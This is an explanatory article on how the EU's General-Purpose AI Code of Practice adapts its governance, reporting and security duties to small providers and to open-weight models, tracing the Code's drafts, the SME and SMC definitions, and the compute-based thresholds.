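# How the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adapts its governance duties to small providers and open-weight models

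## What are the governance commitments, and whom do they bind?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 to help these companies comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern every provider, the Act's term for a company or person that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only providers of the most capable models. Part of that chapter sets internal governance rules on who in a company answers for risk, what the company reports to the regulator and what it publishes. The drafters meant these rules to be lighter for small companies, and also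 had to make them work for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### The legal chain

The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its Chapter V regulates general-purpose models in two layers. Article 53 requires all providers of these models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation work, except for the most capable models.

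Article 55 adds four duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reprints them. Such a provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
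- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

This list does not mention boards, risk officers or internal audits. The drafters derived requirements for them from the duty to assess and mitigate risks, read together with recital 114 of the Act, which gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of risk-management policy.

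The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure directly, Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In July 2025, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in this category. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

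The Code's legal basis is Article 56, under which the AI Office encourages codes of practice covering Articles 53 and 55. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) records that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. A provider that signs it, called a Signatory, can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance by other means. CSET described this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", which is too strong, because the final chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

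A company that refuses to sign the Code is not bound by it but must still comply with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and Article 55 still binds it for any systemic-risk model it places on the EU market. The original Article 56 also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the Union by an implementing act, a type of binding Commission measure. A comparison of the old and new wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* shows that a 2026 amendment removed that option. The Commission can still issue its own common rules if the Code proves inadequate.

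### Dates

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information, demanding access to a model and ordering a recall, took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

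The EU amended the Act through a simplification law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers began. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices or recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also changed Articles 111 and 113, which contain the Act's timetable, but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

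### The drafting

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and they began work in October 2024 in four working groups. Working Group 1 wrote the rules on transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk, with Working Group 2 responsible for risk identification and assessment, Working Group 3 for technical mitigation and Working Group 4 for governance. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired Working Group 4, with the AI governance researchers Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs.

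The first draft came out in November 2024, after a consultation that drew nearly 430 submissions. Its chairs called it "light in detail" and printed open questions beside many of the rules. It was organised into Measures, Sub-Measures and key performance indicators (KPIs), which were measurable signs that a provider was complying. Eight of the 22 Measures were listed under governance, and they included risk ownership, independent expert assessment, whistleblower protection and public transparency. Two more drafts followed, and the final text came out about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025.

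### The five governance commitments

The final Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. Commitments 2 to 6 cover the technical work of identifying, analysing and reducing risk. Its glossary groups the other five together as "governance mitigations":

- Under Commitment 1, a Signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk, then applies it, keeps it up to date and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
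- Under Commitment 7, it sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the market, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, and it updates the report if that reasoning no longer holds.
- Under Commitment 8, it assigns responsibility for systemic risk at all levels of the organisation, gives the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promotes a healthy risk culture.
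- Under Commitment 9, it reports serious incidents, with a first report due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to health or property.
- Under Commitment 10, it keeps records for the AI Office and publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, but only so far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

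The commitments depend on one another. For example, the Framework must describe how the company has allocated responsibility under Commitment 8, and a serious incident under Commitment 9 can require the company to revise both its Framework and its Model Report. A company excused from one commitment may therefore still have to do much of the work behind it.

### Proportionality to risk and to size

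The Act and the Code use "proportionate" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the first, found in Article 56(2)(d), measures for assessing and managing systemic risk must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. Recital (c) of the final chapter applies the same principle to documentation and reporting, so that greater risk calls for more detail. On this principle alone, a start-up and a multinational with equally dangerous models would have to make the same effort.

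Under Article 56(5), providers' KPIs and reporting commitments "shall reflect differences in size and capacity between various participants". Recital 109 of the Act goes further and calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups, to comply. Recital (h) of the chapter extends this to small mid-cap enterprises (SMCs), which have outgrown the SME limits but remain fairly small. It gives exemption from some reporting commitments as an example of simplified compliance. Exempt companies may still report voluntarily.

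The binding provision, Article 56(5), covers only key performance indicators (KPIs) and reporting, not evaluating a model, securing it or deciding whether its risks are acceptable. The drafters dropped KPIs from the third draft onwards, so the article's wording directly applies only to the Code's reporting commitments. Recital 109 is broader, but a recital guides the reading of a law and creates no duty by itself. The drafters also made their wording on simplified ways of compliance more guarded, changing "will be provided where appropriate" in the first draft to "should be possible as proportionate" in the final chapter.

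A provider's size and risk can also justify opposite treatment. The first draft listed a provider that "lacks relevant expertise" among the cases in which detailed risk assessment was particularly important. A small, young company with a very capable model and hardly any safety staff would have a claim to lighter duties because of its size but would need closer scrutiny because of its inexperience. The chapter gives no formula for weighing the two, although its recital (i) directs Signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risk. That seems to give risk more weight than size in doubtful cases.

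### Which companies count as small

The chapter uses the terms SME and SMC without defining them in its glossary. The definitions come from two European Commission recommendations, and the AI Act has referred to both in its own list of definitions since July 2026. The *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003) defines SMEs. Recommendation (EU) 2025/1099 of 21 May 2025 added the SMC category, with limits three times as high as those for SMEs.

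| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance-sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| SMC | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

To qualify, a company must stay under the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits. This matters for AI developers, which can raise and spend large sums before they sell much. A laboratory with 200 employees, €20 million in turnover and €1 billion in the bank would still be an SME if no other company's figures counted towards its own. Neither definition depends on computing power, which the Act uses to presume systemic risk.

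Ownership can affect whether a company counts as an SME. Under the 2003 rules, a company that holds at least 25% of another's capital or voting rights, without controlling it, is normally its "partner". The smaller company must then add a proportional share of the partner's staff and finances to its own. If a corporation with 10,000 employees owns 30% of a 100-person developer, the developer counts as having 3,100 staff and is no longer an SME. If one company controls another, for instance through a majority of voting rights, the two are "linked" and all of the owner's figures count. The 2025 recommendation also distinguishes partner and linked enterprises.

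Venture capital firms, universities and institutional investors may hold 25% or more of a company without becoming partners, provided that they do not control it. A company generally cannot be an SME if a public body controls 25% or more of it. An SME loses its status only after exceeding the limits for two consecutive accounting periods. A start-up without approved accounts may use a good-faith estimate.

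The simplification law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains why it includes SMCs. They face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and a company that outgrows the SME category would otherwise have to meet the rules for large enterprises all at once. In June 2026, Parliament and Council negotiators provisionally agreed on higher SMC limits for other laws, such as those on financial markets and prospectuses. These limits are 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million in assets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid cap companies* (2026). They do not carry over automatically to the AI Act, which refers to the 2025 recommendation.

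### A small number of providers

The governance commitments apply only to providers of systemic-risk models, so they do not bind most small developers. A start-up that trains a modest general-purpose model has duties under Article 53 but not Article 55. If it signs the Code, Article 56(7) allows it to limit its adherence to the Article 53 obligations. The Commission's list of Signatories includes specialised developers such as Black Forest Labs and Pleias alongside Google and Microsoft, but being on the list does not mean that a company has a systemic-risk model. The reliefs for smaller companies in the Safety and Security chapter matter only to a company with fewer than 750 staff that has built one of the most capable models on the market, and the number of such companies is disputed.

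The drafters assumed throughout that few providers of any size would be in scope. The first draft was based on the assumption, set out in an explanatory box, that there would be "a small number" of both systemic-risk models and their providers. The chairs wrote that if the numbers grew, later drafts might need significant changes, such as "a more detailed tiered system of Measures" focused on the models with the largest systemic risks. These tiers would have been based on how dangerous a model was, so a small company with a highly dangerous model would have gained nothing from them.

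By July 2025 the chairs had said that they drafted for "only about 5-15 providers" and had repeatedly told the AI Office so. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces their statement. The figure was a drafting assumption, not a count of companies. The chairs doubted that it would last, because the definition of systemic risk moves with the frontier while the threshold of 10^25 operations is fixed. Estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed that threshold within a few years.

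They now proposed narrowing the law's scope. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore criteria other than computing power, and announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. Under all of these changes, relief would depend on the model and its capabilities, so a large company could benefit as readily as a small one.

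## What may a small provider do more simply?

Under the final Safety and Security chapter, SMEs and SMCs may use simpler internal oversight, write a less detailed Model Report and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. Every other duty applies to them in full. The drafters first tried several other ways of allowing for company size, and some of the discarded provisions were clearer about what small companies could leave out.

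### The first and second drafts

The first draft of the Code, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, included proportionality to a provider's size among its six drafting principles. SMEs and start-ups would get simplified ways to comply "where appropriate", and the KPIs for systemic-risk models would also reflect differences in size and capacity. The governance rules had no KPIs yet, so the KPI adjustment did not affect them.

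The drafters raised size again in an open question under Measure 15, which required companies to assign responsibility and resources for systemic risk to their executives and board. They asked whether these rules should depend on "provider size or other relevant characteristics", and if so, how. They did not ask this about Measure 16, which required a yearly assessment of the company's Framework. Elsewhere they asked whether the AI Office could help SMEs obtain independent expert assessments, and what kind of standard documentation template might cut costs for smaller providers.

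Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) answered the question about Measure 15 in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by writing separate KPIs for SMEs and larger companies. Under KPI 14.1, an SME had to make one member of its executive team responsible for risk management and give that person enough staff, time and support. A larger company had to appoint a Chief Risk Officer or equivalent, backed by a well-staffed risk function.

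KPI 14.2 covered the supervisory side of a company's management body, the people who oversee its executives. In an SME, some of them had to take responsibility for overseeing risk management and have the resources to do so. A larger company also needed an internal audit function that reported directly to these people, who might form a risk or audit committee.

The version for larger companies followed the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines model, which separates the people whose work creates risk, those who help manage and monitor it, and those who independently check that the arrangements work. Commitment 14, which stood above these KPIs, required every company to divide responsibility in a similar way, so an SME could do without some of the departments but still had to separate these roles.

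Being small could also mean extra work. Under Commitment 16, a company that lacked the in-house expertise to assess a risk had to seek external assessors for it before release. A start-up with no biosecurity specialists, for example, was more likely to have to do this than a large laboratory with a team of them.

The second draft set a size limit for whistleblowing that was unrelated to the SME definition. Under Commitment 18, companies with more than 50 employees had to set up reporting channels in line with Directive (EU) 2019/1937, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. They had to name an impartial person or department to handle reports, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The draft only encouraged companies with fewer than 50 employees to protect whistleblowers, in particular by ruling out retaliation and telling staff once a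 year about any AI Office mailbox for complaints. The drafters said they had added this wording for small companies outside the Directive. A company with 60 employees could therefore use the lighter KPIs but had the full whistleblowing duties.

### The third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., March 2025) removed all the KPIs and said stakeholders should not expect any in the final version. It also removed the sentence in the drafting principles about the size of systemic-risk providers, which had referred only to KPIs.

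The draft's notes on individual measures often give "specification gaming" as the reason, meaning that a company could hit a measurable target without achieving its purpose. In one case, the drafters had proposed counting the engineering hours a company spent on drawing out a model's full capabilities, but concluded that this did not suit the size and structure of many providers.

Small companies lost less than these deletions suggest. The Safety and Security section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, had its own recital in favour of simplified compliance for SMEs. It also made allowances for size in five measures on risk analysis:

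- Evaluation results sent to the AI Office had to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or a leading scientific journal. An SME that lacked the expertise or money for this had to notify the AI Office and agree on an alternative with it (Measure II.4.5).
- A company that knew too little about the products built on its model had to make its best efforts to get the information from the firms using it. What this required of an SME depended on its size and capacity (Measure II.4.7).
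- An SME that could not involve outside experts or affected groups in its evaluations had to ask the AI Office for assistance (Measure II.4.8).
- Companies had to do exploratory research on risk, but only as much as was appropriate for the size of the organisation (Measure II.4.9).
- Larger companies had to share their evaluation tools and best practices, while SMEs only had to make their best efforts to use them (Measure II.4.10).

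SMEs could also leave five items out of their Model Reports. These were:

- the grounds for considering each evaluation state-of-the-art;
- evidence that its results were valid and reproducible;
- an account of how well it covered the model's expected uses;
- findings from exploratory research and open-ended adversarial testing;
- a list of the tools and practices the company had shared.

This reduced the paperwork without excusing an SME from the testing itself.

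None of these provisions survived in the same form. The trade association ACT | The App Association had criticised the negotiated alternative in Measure II.4.5 as unpredictable. The final chapter omits both that alternative and the comparison with leading journals, and requires "high scientific and technical rigour" from companies of every size. It also drops the duty to share tools, which would have given SMEs access to methods developed by richer competitors, and has only a recital on the advantages of sharing.

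The third draft no longer had the 50-employee threshold for whistleblowing or the list of channels and deadlines. Its Commitment II.13 prohibited every Signatory, whatever its headcount, from retaliating against workers who gave the AI Office or national authorities information about systemic risks. In the final chapter, Measure 8.3 lists a whistleblower policy and a ban on retaliation only as examples of what indicates a healthy risk culture. For a company with 30 employees, protection against retaliation went from a recommendation to a firm commitment and then to one possible sign of good practice. The Whistleblower Directive applies separately, with its own rules on who is covered.

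### Four roles in the final chapter

The final text's main simplifications for small providers are in Measure 8.1, which divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. The measure includes simpler versions of three of these roles for SMEs and also for SMCs, a category added after the third draft.

| Role | Standard arrangement | SME or SMC version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the company's risk management | A committee of the management body in its supervisory function, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Mainly one member of the management body in its supervisory function |
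| Ownership: managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the activities that may create risk, such as research or product development, with some tasks passed down to operational managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a Chief Risk Officer, who is not also responsible for research, product development or similar activities | At least one executive with this task |
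| Assurance that the arrangements are adequate | A party such as a Head of Internal Audit, supported by an internal audit function or equivalent and, as appropriate, by outside auditors | Periodic assessment by the management body in its supervisory function, for example by approving the company's Framework assessment |

Even large companies do not have to adopt these arrangements. The Code requires a company only to define the four responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits its governance structure and complexity. If a company adopts all the arrangements in the relevant column, as appropriate for the risks of its models, the Code presumes that it has fulfilled the measure. A company can also comply with a different structure, but it has to show that this structure meets the requirement. A firm just above the SMC limits could therefore argue that a full internal audit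 department would be excessive for an organisation of its complexity. But the words "as appropriate for the systemic risks" mean that the SME version may not be enough for a small company with an especially dangerous model.

Ownership probably has no lighter version for small providers because it requires few additional staff. It falls to people who already run research or product development, and every developer has someone in such a role. The Code also lets the number of management layers below them vary with the organisation's complexity.

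The SME version of support and monitoring is harder to interpret. The standard version bars the responsible executive from also running research, product development or any other core activity that may produce systemic risk. The sentence on SMEs and SMCs does not repeat this ban, though it could be read as leaving it in place. The more natural reading is that a start-up's head of research may also monitor the risks of that research. If the ban still applied, the sentence would simplify almost nothing for small companies, since the standard version already requires only one executive.

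That reading would remove the separation the role depends on, because the same executive could decide to train a riskier model and then assess whether the risk was under control. The chapter's recital (i) counts against using the relief this way, because it ties the interpretation of every measure to the aim of reducing systemic risk. So does Measure 8.3, which lists sufficient independence for risk staff as a sign of a healthy culture. A small company with another executive available would be safer giving the task to that person.

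Assurance also becomes less independent. In a large company, an auditor reports to the supervisory members of the management body. In an SME or SMC, those members make the assessment themselves. If only one director has a supervisory role, that person may be responsible for both oversight and assurance.

Measure 8.2, on resources, has no simplified version for small companies. The management body must oversee the allocation of resources to the people in these roles, and the amounts must be appropriate to the models' risks. A start-up may appoint one person where a larger company has a department, but it must give that person enough time and computing power to do the work.

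### Model Reports and outside evaluators

Under Commitment 7, SMEs and SMCs may reduce the level of detail in their Model Reports "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". This is broader than the third draft's list of five items that an SME could omit, because it can apply to any part of the report. It is also less certain, because an SME must now judge how brief it can be, and the AI Office may disagree.

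The words "to the extent necessary" also imply that an SME qualifies only if it has a real constraint. A laboratory with 200 employees and €1 billion in the bank would struggle to show one, at least for work it could pay for. Even a company with a genuine constraint must cover all the required subjects, including why it considers the risks acceptable, its evaluation results and its safety measures. It is unclear how far the relief affects numerical requirements. For example, a Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A small company could argue that providing three is a way of giving less detail, but the AI Office could reply that five is a minimum.

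None of the ten commitments exempts an SME or SMC from a report, although recital (h) gives exemption from some reporting commitments as an example of simpler compliance. A small company must give the AI Office its Framework, Model Reports and serious incident reports, just as a large one must.

The recital may be partly left over from the third draft, which exempted SMEs from parts of the Model Report. It could also leave room for future exemptions, although it does not specify who would grant them. Until someone grants one, a small company cannot rely on the recital to withhold a report.

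The remaining relief concerns independent external evaluators. Before a model's release, Appendix 3.5 requires qualified outsiders to evaluate it as part of the full risk assessment. After release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures. Providers of any size are exempt from both requirements for models that pose no more risk than an accepted reference model.

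For both stages, SMEs and SMCs may contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources". This partly answers the question about help for SMEs in the first draft, but it creates no right to assistance, and the company's duty remains the same if the AI Office declines.

A company of any size may go without external evaluators before release if it has searched early and still failed to appoint qualified ones. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A company that goes without them must allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. This exception could help a start-up that receives no suitable applications. It is less clear whether the exception covers a start-up that finds a qualified evaluator but cannot afford the fee, since the Code does not mention cost.

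### Duties that stay the same at any size

A small provider must still have a full Framework ready at least two weeks before placing its model on the market. It must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months and send the AI Office each update within five business days of confirming it. The provider can start from a template framework that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has released into the public domain. The template follows the Code's structure and has sections on risk assessment, Model Reports and the allocation of responsibility, but it is not an official AI Office document.

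A small provider must also carry out the full risk assessment. It must identify and analyse systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods, and its evaluators need relevant qualifications, such as a PhD or three years of work in a directly relevant field. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations. If the company cannot show that the risks are acceptable, it may not proceed with the model, even if the reason is a shortage of staff or money.

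Under the security rules, a company of any size may replace a listed safeguard because of its "organisational context and digital infrastructure", provided the replacement achieves the same objective. This might suit a start-up that rents its computers and does not control the building they are in. However, a company without enough in-house security expertise needs regular reviews by independent outsiders, as appropriate to the risk.

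Small providers have the same deadlines as everyone else for reporting serious incidents, and the same retention periods. They must keep incident records for at least five years, and documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after release.

### A start-up and a large laboratory

Suppose a start-up with 60 employees and a laboratory with 2,000 employees both release systemic-risk models with similar capabilities. The start-up qualifies as an SME, and both companies want to be presumed compliant with Measure 8.1.

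The laboratory forms a risk committee from the supervisory members of its management body to handle oversight, while the start-up gives the task to one non-executive director. If the start-up's founders are its only directors and also run the company, it may first have to recruit one.

In both companies, the head of research is responsible for managing the model's risks and for the response if something goes wrong. In the start-up, this person might pass some tasks to two team leaders, while the laboratory might need several layers of managers.

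For support and monitoring, the laboratory appoints a Chief Risk Officer who does not help run research or products. The start-up adds the task to its head of operations' job. On the looser reading of the rule, it could instead choose its head of research, who would then be monitoring their own decisions.

For assurance, the laboratory's head of internal audit has a permanent staff to help examine the arrangements, and reports to the risk committee. The start-up's non-executive director reads the annual Framework assessment, questions the executives about it and decides whether to approve it. The start-up might fill all four roles without hiring anyone, while the laboratory has to pay for a risk executive and an audit team.

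The difference is much smaller outside Measure 8.1. Both companies must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release, although the start-up may describe some of its work more briefly if it lacks capacity. Both must look for external evaluators, and the start-up may ask the AI Office for help. If somebody steals the parameters of either model, its provider must submit a first report within five days of learning that the model was involved. The laboratory may have a standing incident team to do this, while the start-up may have to rely on the same few people who are trying to stop the attack.

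## How can the provider of an open-weight model meet the commitments?

The Safety and Security chapter has no separate rules for open-weight models, so a company that publishes its model's parameters makes the same ten commitments as one that keeps them private. In practice, publishing the parameters ends some duties and makes others easier to meet, but it leaves the provider almost unable to recall a dangerous model.

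### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts providers of certain open-source models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative in the Union. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, because an open release reveals little about either.

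None of this relief applies to systemic-risk models, according to both the European Commission's *General FAQ* and *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown. A developer can therefore be exempt for one model but not for a more powerful successor released under the same licence.

For less capable models, the exemption depends largely on the licence. The European Commission (2025) explained the conditions in guidelines that accompany the Code. Anyone must be free to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish its parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it. A licence does not qualify if it:

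- allows only non-commercial or research use;
- forbids redistribution;
- requires an additional licence once a product passes a certain number of users;
- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The provider may require others to credit it or to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate. It may sell optional support or a premium version, but may not charge for access to the model itself.

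The Safety and Security chapter's provisions on open models apply whenever a model's parameters are "publicly available for download", whatever the licence. A provider can therefore benefit from them even if its model has a non-commercial licence and so does not count as open source under the Act.

### Notification before training

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 training operations. Providers allocate computing power well in advance, so the Commission wants them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the provider's method.

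According to Recital 112 of the Act, this information is especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open-source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. Early notice gives the AI Office time to raise concerns while the provider still has the only copy of the model.

A provider may contest the classification, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot argue that its safeguards remove the systemic risk. In the Commission's view, a model that needs such safeguards still poses the risk, and its provider must keep assessing and mitigating it.

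The provider can also clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU market, including the model's use in products for that market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. A small software firm could therefore become subject to Article 55 duties for a model it did not train.

### Companies that modify an open model

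Once the weights are public, other companies can train the model further. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

If a systemic-risk model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, a company that modifies it using more than a third of that, or 2 × 10^25, becomes the provider of the modified version. The Commission presumes that this version is also a systemic-risk model, so the company must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit drops to a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

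The Commission acknowledged that few modifications might meet this indicative test at present, and described it as mainly forward-looking. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests usually takes far less computing power than the test requires, so someone who does this to an open-weight model and shares the result would normally not become a provider under the test.

That leaves the original provider to plan for such changes. The Commission justified the one-third limit partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will alter the risk. This implies that a provider should generally foresee the effects of smaller ones. Measure 5.1, in the final chapter, supports that reading because it requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust against attacks, including fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

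### The decision to publish

Under Measure 4.2, a company that cannot show that its model's risks are acceptable must restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. The provider of a closed model can do this by switching off access. An open-weight provider can delete its own upload, stop hosting the model and put stricter terms on later versions, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The same limit applies if the Commission uses its power to request a recall.

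The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* recognised this problem. Its Measure 13.1 required companies to describe how they would take a model out of use, but only "where not openly released". The final chapter has no such exception. The words "as necessary" may excuse a provider from a pointless recall, but the risk would still be unacceptable. The provider therefore has to decide whether the risk is acceptable before it publishes the weights.

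Several parts of the risk assessment therefore matter more. The company must leave a safety margin that accounts for later improvements in capability and for the chance that users will disable its safeguards. Its evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous capabilities as people who might misuse the model would. They must also test the safeguards under attack, to the extent the company relies on them.

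An open-weight provider also has fewer safeguards to choose from. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs work on the provider's own service, but someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Removing dangerous material from the training data affects every copy, although a user may be able to train the knowledge back in. The chapter also lists tools that help others reduce the risk, and an open-weight provider could publish these with its model.

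A provider can also delay releasing the weights. Measure 5.1 lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as an example of a safeguard. The provider might offer the model through its own service for some months, study how people use it and then decide whether to release the weights. This would reveal some forms of misuse, but not what people could do after retraining the model, so the provider would still have to test that itself.

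### Security before and after publication

Commitment 6 requires companies to protect a model from theft and unauthorised release. Their plans must cover at least insiders and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. The listed safeguards include encrypting stored parameters, recording every device that holds them, running background checks on staff with access, and isolating the model so it cannot copy itself elsewhere.

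The security duties end when the provider makes the parameters publicly available or securely deletes them. The drafters took this position from the start, since there is no point in guarding parameters that anyone can download. Until then, an open-weight provider has the same security duties as a closed one. If someone steals the parameters a week before the planned release, the provider must still report the theft as a serious incident.

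Publishing one version of a model does not necessarily end the provider's duties for its other versions. Many developers also have a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. The second draft's security measures explicitly covered all unreleased versions. The final text is less explicit, but its definition of a model includes versions with different safeguards, so a provider should keep protecting any unpublished versions.

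A model is also exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one downloadable model. The exemption covers both open and closed models, and the downloadable model can come from another company. The rationale is that thieves would gain little from stealing a model worse than one they could download. The chapter does not specify how to compare models with different strengths, so a provider could not safely rely on the exemption for a model that is worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at biology.

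### Access for outside evaluators

Under Measure 3.5, the free access that companies give outside evaluators after a model's release also covers its chains of thought (the written reasoning that some models produce before answering). A company may provide this access through an online interface, on its premises, on its own hardware or by publishing the model's parameters.

An open release can cover much of this duty without any special arrangement, because evaluators can run the published version, read its chains of thought and retrain it. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argues in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that the more transparent open systems enable robust and verifiable research on the risks that the Code addresses.

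If the provider also has an unpublished helpful-only version, evaluators need access to that as well. Publishing it would satisfy the measure but might be dangerous, so controlled access would often be better. The measure requires "adequate free access", but it is less clear who pays for the computers needed to run a large open model. Evaluators who cannot afford the hardware may not get much from a free download.

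In the second draft, this relief depended on the licence. Under Measure 16.2, providers could give access by releasing a model under a free and open-source licence, while those whose models were open-weight but not open-source had to facilitate research on them. The final measure drops this distinction and also bars companies from retaliating against evaluators who follow its rules, for example by taking legal action over their findings.

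Appendix 3.5 requires an external evaluation before release, which publication cannot replace. An open-weight provider therefore has to give evaluators private access to the model in advance, and a small provider may ask the AI Office for help with this.

### Similarly safe or safer models

A provider can avoid some duties by showing that its model is no more dangerous than one with acceptable risks. Samwald and colleagues call the model used for comparison a "safe reference model" and the model that passes a "similarly safe or safer model". Providers of closed models can do this too. A provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify on the risk of cyberattacks but not on the risk of biological weapons.

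A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

- It came onto the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- The company making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

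The company then compares its new model with the reference model. It must identify the new model's systemic risks and find no materially different way the harm could occur. The new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Finally, the company must not know of any other difference that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous. It must allow a wide enough margin for measurement errors and missing information.

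If the model passes, its provider does not have to use external evaluators for that risk before release or give them access afterwards. If it passes for every identified risk, the provider does not have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months or publish a summary of the report. If all the provider's models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its Framework either.

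The provider must still evaluate the model itself, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison. The exemption from six-monthly updates does not cover updates needed for another reason, such as a serious incident.

A reference model can lose its status, for instance if new evidence shows that it is dangerous. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it had skipped, including external evaluation. If the new model is open-weight, people can keep downloading and copying it during those six months, and the provider could not undo the release if the results were bad.

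#### Do downloadable weights give "sufficient visibility"?

The chapter assumes that a Signatory has sufficient visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model if the Signatory has all the information it would need for the full risk assessment, "including the model parameters". The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, not a complete list, so downloadable weights meet only part of this test.

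A company that has the weights can examine the architecture, run benchmarks and test the safeguards by trying to remove them. It may still know little about the training data or the methods used to make the model safer. Detailed documentation from the original developer could fill some of these gaps. A company might also show that it has sufficient visibility without relying on the assumption, since the general condition refers to "relevant" characteristics and does not require every detail.

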